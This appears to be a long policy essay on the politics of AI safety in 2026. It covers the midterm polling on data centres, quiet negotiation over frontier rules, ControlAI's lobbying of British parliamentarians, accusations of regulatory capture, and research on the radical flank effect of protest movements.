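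There is more evidence for issue ownership. The advocacy group Climate Power says a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). A lead that size is compatible with widespread distrust of both parties. For example, Democrats would lead by 21 points if 39% of voters trusted them, 18% trusted Republicans and 43% trusted neither.

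But the NBC exit poll gave Democrats the edge on every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). In a Navigator Research survey of 3,000 midterm voters, respondents saw Democrats as more focused than Republicans on health care by 21 points and on inflation by 20 (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026, *The Receipts*). A 21-point lead on data centres therefore looks ordinary for 2026, although the polls are only roughly comparable, because being seen as focused on an issue differs from being trusted with it.

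Such leads can also reverse within a few years. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that more people agreed with Democrats than with Republicans on the budget deficit in 2016, by 3 points. Republicans led by 8 points in 2023, and Democrats led by 2 points in July 2026.

General unhappiness explains most of the pattern. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) quotes exit-poll figures showing that about 74% of voters called the war with Iran a crucial or major factor, and 62% of those voters backed Democrats. Boston 25 News reports that about 6 in 10 voters who cited the cost of living did the same. Democrats won roughly 54% of all voters, so people who named almost any grievance were more likely than average to support them. The lean was a little stronger among those who called AI crucial, but that group is limited to voters with more intense views,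 while the Iran figure also includes people who called the war a major factor.

The August survey is the best evidence that AI had some effect of its own. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But they do not mention accounting for views of Trump or the economy. Trump has said that people who don't want a data centre must want to live in "squalor", and his support for data centres may have turned some voters against them.

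Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump (Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). The numbers don't support this, because if the 23% of voters who called AI crucial split two to one for Democrats, everyone else still favoured Democrats by about 3 points.

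### What the politicians did

During the campaign, candidates from both parties competed to sound tougher on data centres. A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, found that both parties had gone from mostly positive to clearly negative about them, and that Republicans were more negative. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, placed new restrictions on data centres after his Republican opponent accused him of being too friendly to technology firms. AI was politicised in that race, but both parties moved towards a tougher position.

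Republican officials saw the danger early. In December 2025 a Trump adviser told Fortune (2025) that, among leading Republicans, the party's governors were the most worried about a backlash. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, later warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around" the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted lost, as did Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton in Texas, who had both turned against data centres during the year. Abbott's opponent called his halt to state permits a pause "in name only".

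Republicans could conclude from the Texas results that they should have switched sooner, or that switching is useless while the president is praising data centres. The results don't show which conclusion is right, because all three men might have lost over prices alone.

Sponsorship of the frontier safety bills is less reassuring. In July, Republicans co-led both main House proposals. By early December, Obernolte was still not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, Celeste Maloy of Utah was the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act came from a Democrat.

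Three bills are too few to show a trend, and Republicans may not have changed their minds, since Democrats needed Republican partners less after the election. But the effect on voters could be the same. If Democrats write the bills and Trump calls the danger a hoax, Republican voters, who were already worried about AI, will hear the kind of cue that Druckman and colleagues tested.

### Whether keeping quiet would help

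*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends that safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and take no position on unrelated issues, so that AI safety does not become partisan as climate did. The more public someone's role in AI safety, the less they should say about issues such as housing or the Middle East. Advocates should also seek champions in both parties, because a universal message such as "we don't want everyone to die" will not keep the issue bipartisan by itself.

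One commenter under the essay thinks advocates should join the left, which already distrusts the AI companies. The essay's author replies that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, and that Republicans will hold power for years regardless of the midterm results. After November that second point applies mainly to the presidency, but a president can veto a bill or repeal a predecessor's policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

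The essay does not recommend silence about AI itself. It argues that a movement asking governments to regulate the richest companies in the world is already in politics, and that opponents will try to break up any agreement between the parties. The record supports this. Leading the Future started when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, and Trump tied himself to the industry without prompting from safety advocates. If advocates had said nothing, voters would still have heard about AI from Trump and from candidates campaigning against data centres.

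Delay could still be useful if it gave Congress time to pass legislation before the parties took opposing positions. That argument was stronger in the spring of 2026 than it is now, because a presidential campaign is about to begin.

Who raises the issue may matter more than how much attention it gets. Steve Bannon and his audience helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, managed a Republican senator's campaign in Texas in 2014. Hearing about the dangers of AI from people like these gives a Republican voter a very different cue than hearing about them from Bernie Sanders.

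## What quiet negotiation has achieved and what it depends on

Leicht wants officials, experts and companies to settle frontier safety rules before voters and party leaders take sides. These groups have been trying to do this since 2023. Quiet negotiation has produced government testing bodies, company promises and some binding duties in Europe, but in Washington its results have depended heavily on who was president.

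### How the quiet route works

Much of quiet negotiation is briefing people who can act. In late November 2026, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His warning drew on a briefing from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and on talks with the heads of AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked the Institute to publish its letter. Burnham had more reason to believe the Institute than a campaign group giving the same warning, because the Institute works for him and had tested the models.

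Closed meetings let negotiators offer concessions that they could not defend individually in public. A Republican might accept federal audits if a Democrat accepts some pre-emption, but neither wants to announce a concession before the other has agreed to anything. Obernolte and Trahan negotiated their first draft this way.

Someone also has to draft the legislation. Legislators have small staffs, and a finished draft saves them months. ControlAI had parliamentary lawyers write a full bill and took it to 10 Downing Street, and its *Campaign Statement* invites legislators to introduce the bill. Anthropic's draft circulated in Congress in October 2026. Even when officials or an expert group do the drafting, as in California before SB 53, they usually ask the companies which tests are practical. Consulting the companies improves the draft but also gives them a chance to weaken it.

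Leicht also proposes that AI companies and their critics coordinate their political spending to keep candidates off the subject. In 2026 the two main AI super PAC networks spent against each other. The industry's ads mostly avoided AI, but candidates in both parties still campaigned on data centres. Frontier safety did stay in the background of most races, but it probably would have without any spending, so there is little evidence that money can do what Leicht hopes.

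### The record since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. President Biden's executive order that October made some of this mandatory by requiring developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. A president can revoke an executive order without a vote, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

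Some of the work outlived the order. The testing body that the Commerce Department set up in the same period still exists, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). California reused the order's threshold in SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act has been harder to undo because it is a statute. The first draft, from 2021, did not cover general-purpose models. Negotiators added duties for them after ChatGPT appeared and settled the terms in closed talks in December 2023, although France, Germany and Italy had argued for self-regulation. Developers of the most capable models must keep assessing and reducing serious risks, secure their systems and report serious incidents promptly, as TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* summarises. Independent experts then wrote a code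 of practice on how to comply, and companies commented on the drafts. Most of the leading American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

Those duties took effect in August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine developers over them for another year. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, until as late as December 2027, but it left the frontier duties unchanged. One likely reason is that the high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of ordinary businesses, while the frontier duties apply to a handful of developers that already had similar policies. The Act is the best result on this list, but the negotiations were not entirely quiet, since ChatGPT had made AI front-page news across Europe while they were under way.

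International summits have produced less. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its declaration. During the New Delhi summit a year later, the Labour peer Lord Hunt called for a British-led moratorium on superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he complained that governments were competing for investment from the companies they ought to restrain.

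The Seoul promises have probably mattered more than any of the declarations. By the time SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory, many large developers had already written one.

Britain's institute is the strongest organisation to come out of this period. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But it depends on other people's consent. The White House once barred American companies from giving Britain access to their latest models, and lifted the ban after Britain's AI minister lobbied against it (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments in Parliament on statutory powers for the institute.

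The British government has also been seeking powers over AI companies without much publicity. In October 2026 it added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers still have not produced the comprehensive AI law they had promised two years earlier.

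In the United States, the Trump administration has preferred to deal with companies directly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. No bill could have moved that fast, but outsiders can't easily find out what the companies agreed to, and the next company has no published rule to follow. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less accountable and less stable than a statute.

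On 29 September the leading developers signed an accord with Trump on safety testing. According to AP, it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The companies had made much the same promises to Biden three years and several model generations earlier.

### Leicht's bargain

Quiet negotiation depends on companies having an incentive to compromise, and Leicht thinks the prospect of populism can provide it. A company that refuses every rule gives its critics a reason to stir up the public. The company gains a few months without regulation, then faces a much harsher law. The experts it could negotiate with today do not want to wreck the industry, but the populists those experts might call on could be willing to.

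He also rejects the comparison with tobacco, where poorly funded campaign groups could beat rich companies only by going to the public. AI safety advocates have plenty of money and good access in Washington, so he thinks they can reach a deal while the threat is still approaching.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal on audits and incident reporting would cost the industry $1 billion, and that refusing it would leave a 40% chance of a harsh law costing $6 billion. Refusing then has an expected cost of $2.4 billion (0.4 × $6 billion), so accepting is cheaper if the deal removes the threat of that law. In that case, the industry should accept whenever it thinks the harsh law is more than about 17% likely, because one-sixth of $6 billion is $1 billion.

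Small changes reverse the answer:

| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of the deal | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh law is 40% likely and the deal prevents it | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion | Deal |
| Industry thinks the harsh law is only 10% likely | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | Refuse |
| $0.3 billion of political spending cuts the chance from 40% to 10% | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | Refuse and spend |
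| Quiet postpones the threat by four years | $0.98 billion | $1.0 billion | Refuse, just |
| The deal only cuts the chance from 40% to 30% | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | Refuse |

For most of 2026, companies had reason to doubt the threat of regulation. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues, Republicans controlled Congress, and the best-known sponsor of a state safety law had just lost a primary in which the industry spent heavily against him. A company might reasonably have preferred funding a super PAC to negotiating.

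The postponement case is more awkward for Leicht, because it follows from his own advice. If advocates succeed in keeping AI out of politics, they also make the threat to the industry more distant. The table assumes that the industry discounts future costs by 20% a year, so a $2.4 billion cost shrinks to $0.98 billion if it is four years away. Leicht would answer that public anger is coming whatever advocates do, and that he wants to delay it only until about the next presidential election. That is consistent with the table, since refusing would still cost $1.54 billion after a two-year delay. But if keeping AI out of politics removed the threat altogether, companies would have no reason to pay for a deal. Leicht's bargain therefore works best when somebody else, such as Bernie Sanders or Steve Bannon, keeps frightening the industry, which means that even negotiators who stay quiet rely on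 public pressure.

The last row of the table shows what may be the hardest problem. Advocates who sign a deal cannot promise that Sanders will stop asking for a halt, or that Illinois will not pass a stricter law next year. A company that pays for a deal may still face the harsh law. With these numbers, a deal is worth having only if it cuts the chance of a harsh law by at least 17 percentage points. Pre-emption is one of the few things a negotiator can offer that would bind other people, or at least the states, which helps explain why companies want it so badly.

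The model also treats the industry as one actor. If Anthropic accepts a deal and its rivals refuse, Anthropic alone makes the concessions, and the public may be just as angry with AI companies as before. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November, quoted in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Events in the autumn of 2026 fit the bargaining claim fairly well, because the companies' offers improved as the threat grew. In September they offered voluntary measures. By the end of November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Amodei was proposing that officials be able to block models. However, much of the threat came from incidents and an election, which negotiators did not bring about, and the companies may have been responding to their own models. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model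 by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, an expensive step if the only aim was to influence a bill.

### Whether insiders say what they think

Some of the sharpest criticism of quiet negotiation comes from people who also spend their time talking to politicians. They object more to what advocates say in private meetings than to the fact that the meetings are private.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying strategy, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that most policy organisations have misunderstood their problem. He divides lobbying into getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, persuading them and giving them something to do. In his view, organisations worry about persuasion, so they try to sound respectable and talk about lesser risks. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers also want to stay alive. Most lawmakers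 he meets have never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it.

His "spectre" is whatever keeps producing clever reasons not to tell them. He blames fear of sounding extreme and the many friendships and careers that connect safety advocates to AI companies. His explanation is hard to test because someone who sincerely favours better evaluations over a ban would behave much like someone avoiding the subject.

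Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that the greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

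Soares thinks timid proposals also look suspicious, because people who believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite. He pointed to Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a way to lose to China or protect large incumbents, as if nobody had told them that lives were at stake.

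Soares admits that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already thought. His evidence about SB 1047 is also weak because neither Cruz nor Vance had any say in whether it became law. Newsom did, and a year later he signed a milder bill.

He has better evidence that candour does not always repel people. When he and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, five of the about seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Officials who agree in private may still take no visible action.

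In the replies collected with *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter agrees that people should state their concerns plainly, but thinks it is a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the listener has never considered it. Soares answers that he wants people to name the real problem, politely if they like, and not to feign certainty. By his standard, someone who mainly fears superintelligence fails if they talk only about terrorists making bioweapons.

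Advocates can be candid about the risk without a mass movement. An adviser can tell a senator in private that AI may kill everyone and then negotiate over audits, which is compatible with Leicht's strategy. Candour does rule out one form of quiet negotiation, in which advocates hide their main reason for a policy because the policy is easier to sell without it. It may also make the modest measures harder to defend, since a senator who believes the warning will ask why audits are enough.

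### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI has tried candour on a larger scale than anyone else. Since late 2024 its staff have met British parliamentarians privately, one at a time and mostly after contacting them cold, to tell them about the risk of extinction and ask for a public signature. Each signature shows hesitant colleagues that they would not be alone.

The statement that lawmakers sign is milder than ControlAI's aim of prohibiting superintelligence. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Lawmakers can sign it without predicting extinction or endorsing a ban.

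*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers had gathered 125 signers for the statement in more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. An earlier ControlAI account, *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, gave a figure of one in three.

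If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician, a 48.5% signing rate gives about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 signatories must have signed without being briefed first. Messages from ControlAI's mailing list account for perhaps 5 to 10 of those. The signatories included 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

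The comparison also says that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which seems too high. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two houses at Westminster, but it also counts signers from the devolved legislatures. The 93 Westminster signers would be about 6.6% of that total.

Whether 46 MPs is a lot is debatable. When the count was 35, a critic replying to Alfour found a motion on chatbots that 33 MPs had signed within weeks. The critic also searched for what five randomly chosen signers had said about AI, and only one had spoken about the larger dangers. Another commenter said attention may be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires legislators who really hold the underlying view. Alfour expected support to snowball, but Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized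 as a national and global security threat?*, still put it at "more than 125" at the end of July.

The campaign did get some supporters to go further. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with 11 co-sponsors, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The bill demands much more than the original statement did, yet it drew at least three-quarters as many MPs and peers, so probably not all of them were people who would sign anything.

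None of this has become law so far. The government refused to support the ban and rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government help, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out. The letter had also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. In November he committed to seeking one, but it would be a broad agreement on human control, and his office credited the AI Security Institute and company heads.

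ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while companies meet ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, against about one for ControlAI. Meetings don't prove influence, and ministers have good reasons to talk to companies. But the British government controls most of what Parliament passes, so convincing one minister may achieve as much as convincing dozens of backbenchers.

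ControlAI gained signers about twice as fast as Zero Hour, a climate group that took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians, or roughly 45 a year. It did so on a much less familiar subject. But the group in the comparison with the clearest legislative success, Friends of the Earth, campaigned through the public. Starting in 2005, it got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. Climate change was already widely accepted by then, so ControlAI could not simply have copied the method in 2024. Still, the case suggests that briefings may need support from constituents before a government acts.

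### The charge of regulatory capture

Even a sensible rule can fail if people distrust whoever negotiated it. They may suspect regulatory capture, in which companies get rules or a regulator that serve them at the public's expense, for example by keeping out smaller rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, has been accusing Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he called its lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

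Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei published his proposals on 30 November. Besides the powers to block models and the waiting period already described, Amodei wanted developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. According to Axios, Sacks replied that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

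A fixed audit cost takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. This matters for deciding who has to comply. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits only of large developers, so the start-up would not have to pay for them.

Sacks made a narrower version of the argument in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He may be right as computing gets cheaper. But the older threshold of 10^26 already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, which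 is a good safety reason to lower it. The same clause can close a real gap and burden a company's competitors, and the company's motives don't determine whether the clause is good.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which people sue after a product harms them, than on an approval system (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives large companies no regulator to capture, but it works poorly for catastrophes, because no developer could pay the damages and there might be nobody left to sue.

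Critics on the other side suspect Amodei of asking for too little. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as Common Dreams reports. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had already argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). These critics fear that the rules would let the largest AI companies carry on, whereas Sacks fears that only those companies could survive them. Both can cite Anthropic's role in writing the proposal.

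Company support therefore both helps and hurts negotiators. It shows that a rule is practical and removes a rich opponent, but *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. A member of Congress who adopts a company's text has to explain where it came from. Negotiators could publish what each company asked for and which requests they accepted, which would make it easier to judge whether companies had captured the process. But companies would then have to defend their concessions in public, and might offer fewer.

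## Protest movements and their effect on moderate advocates

A salient issue does not always produce a protest movement. In 2026 Americans worried about prices more than anything else, but hardly anyone marched against inflation. Movements can also form around issues that few people think about. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

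Social Change Lab studies what turns concern into a movement. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a member of the group lists five ingredients: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political system open to change. Rising salience may supply the grievances, but a movement still needs people to organise it.

In San Francisco, protest turnout did not rise with public salience. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic drew a couple of hundred people at most. On 20 October a new group, Irreplaceable, held rallies in 50 American cities and campuses, and about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)). Some 150 came to another protest there on 14 November, according to Zougla.gr's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). London's protests did grow, from a few dozen people in summer 2025 to about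 300 in February 2026 and roughly 1,000 on 21 November.

### Whether a movement can keep up with the technology

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues mainly against creating a movement on purpose. He has in mind funders and safety organisations that recruit sympathetic people, teach them the arguments about catastrophe, and call on them when a bill needs support.

Leicht first argues that members of a movement commit to a few specific demands and judge success by them, so a change of demand can feel like betrayal. But frontier safety needs demands that change, because which rules are useful depends on things like how competitive Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from the later stages of training. He thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10^25 training operations, its demand would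 have been unworkable by 2025.

The second example has aged oddly, because Anthropic now recommends the same 10^25 threshold. When a movement is stuck with an old demand, advances in the technology may lead others to adopt it.

Protesters have also changed their demands quickly. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race wanted company heads to commit to a pause if all their rivals did the same. By November it wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, and it timed its protests for the week before Presidents Trump and Xi met. The change does not seem to have split the group, though a few hundred committed people can change course more easily than a large membership.

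Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united many kinds of Eurosceptic around one demand. He says the campaign could not move these supporters to another issue, and cites the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, who had led that party, won 14% of the national vote in 2024 with a new party, Reform UK, which campaigned mainly on immigration. Movements can evidently take up new demands, but they tend to choose whatever angers their supporters, which does little to help advocates who need support for policies such as incident reporting.

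Leicht also thinks members wouldn't see any progress, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling from 10% to 8%. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths, which made it easy to justify moving on from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits.

Members of the campaign against nuclear weapons couldn't observe the risk of war either, but they could count warheads and treaties, and the campaign still brought around a million people to a march in New York in June 1982. A better audit standard gives the members of an AI movement little to celebrate, so the movement will probably prefer treaties and bans, which are easier to count.

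### Whether other grievances take over

The London protests are a small test of Leicht's prediction that more popular grievances would displace concern about catastrophe. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a mixed crowd. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while an academic who had won a class action against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers brought up data centres and water. A group of illustrators objected to AI companies copying their work, and several people thought AI was mostly good for making memes.

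By the autumn each group was organising its own march. At PauseAI's march in November, the people quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about extinction and loss of control. At Pull the Plug's march on 5 December, banners called for a halt to data centres, and the marchers quoted in ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) complained about jobs, farmland and corporate power.

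This fits Leicht's prediction for the broader group but not for PauseAI, which kept its message and drew about three times as many people in November as the joint march had. However, reporters chose whom to quote, and a few interviews aren't enough to establish what a thousand people believe.

Irreplaceable shows that people with different grievances can share a demand. Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, and protesters at its San Francisco rally carried signs attacking "Big Tech" and data centres' water use. But the rally's main demand was a freeze on AI development until Congress writes rules, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

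Leicht would reply that they may not share it for long. A movement helps a policy organisation only if politicians believe that passing a particular measure will win over the movement's supporters. If half the protesters came because of concerns about water, a politician can offer them a water rule instead of a frontier safety law. No AI movement has yet had to choose between the two, so his main fear remains untested.

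### Sponsored support

Astroturfing means making a sponsored campaign look spontaneous. Leicht thinks politicians value public pressure mostly as a sign of what other voters feel. Spread over 435 House districts, 5,000 committed voters come to about 11 per district, too few to matter much on their own. They may represent thousands of others if they wrote in unprompted, but may represent nobody else if a donor paid someone to find and train them.

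Leicht adds that the suspicion would spread to people nobody had recruited. In 2025, Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could trace to the field's major funders. Leicht thinks the 99 to 1 vote against the state-law moratorium avoided this suspicion only because PauseAI's part in it was so small compared with Steve Bannon's.

Opponents can point to the protest movement's funding. The Future of Life Institute, which also lobbies in Washington, is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. Transformer reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

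It is unclear whether the accusation changes any votes, and there seems to be no study of how legislators treat AI safety campaigns once they know who paid for them. Sponsorship doesn't always discredit a campaign. Trade unions employ organisers and tell members when to call Congress, and politicians still listen because everyone knows that the members exist and who pays the staff. A safety group that publishes its donors and can bring real constituents to a meeting is in a similar position. A group that hides its funding and is found out would probably do the damage Leicht describes.

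### The radical flank effect

Leicht also worries that extremists will discredit experts. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates the radical flank effect. It can help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or hurt them by leading the public to decide that the whole movement is irrational.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022) presents his work as evidence that radicals help, since moderate groups received more money when radical action peaked. But white donors may have been growing more sympathetic anyway, and there is no control group to rule this out.

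*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about a campaign group whose aims and tactics were each either moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

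Radical tactics by one group raised support for a more moderate group by about 14% of a standard deviation in two experiments, one on climate and one on animal rights. That is about as much as reading about a banking scandal raised support for bank regulation in Culpepper's experiments. The group using radical tactics lost support. Groups with radical aims also lost support, but their aims made no clear difference to support for the moderates.

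Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Social Change Lab reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with the largest increase among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the work as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

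A United Nations climate summit during the same fortnight could explain some of the rise, but it is less likely to explain all of it because the rise was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not rise with that awareness, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Social Change Lab has also taken money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest.

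The largest experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, provides contrary evidence. It surveyed 8,001 French people, some of whom saw a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops, and a moderate group did not benefit.

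Smaller studies are just as divided. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested the effect on 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the American one. Two other studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that extreme protests turned people against the protesters but not against climate action (Anthropocene Magazine, *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025).

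Extreme tactics reliably hurt the people who use them. They may help moderate organisations a little, but none of these studies found that they increased support for the policies, and the French study found that they reduced it. Safety advocates should give the risk to policy support more weight than the possible benefit to moderates, because a think tank gains little from being better liked if support for its bill falls.

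Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab cites a more hopeful case, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the protests, and the group said they had failed. Rogers told Transformer that they drew much more attention to insulation, which helped moderate groups win changes in policy. Rupert Read, a former spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, thinks the strategy "has been backfiring" (Prospect). Energy bills also rose sharply from that autumn, which would have got people talking about insulation even without the roadblocks.

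### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct. Researchers who are friendlier to protest agree. Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the factions are one group. Social Change Lab suspects that the effect works best in large movements, where the differences are easier to see.

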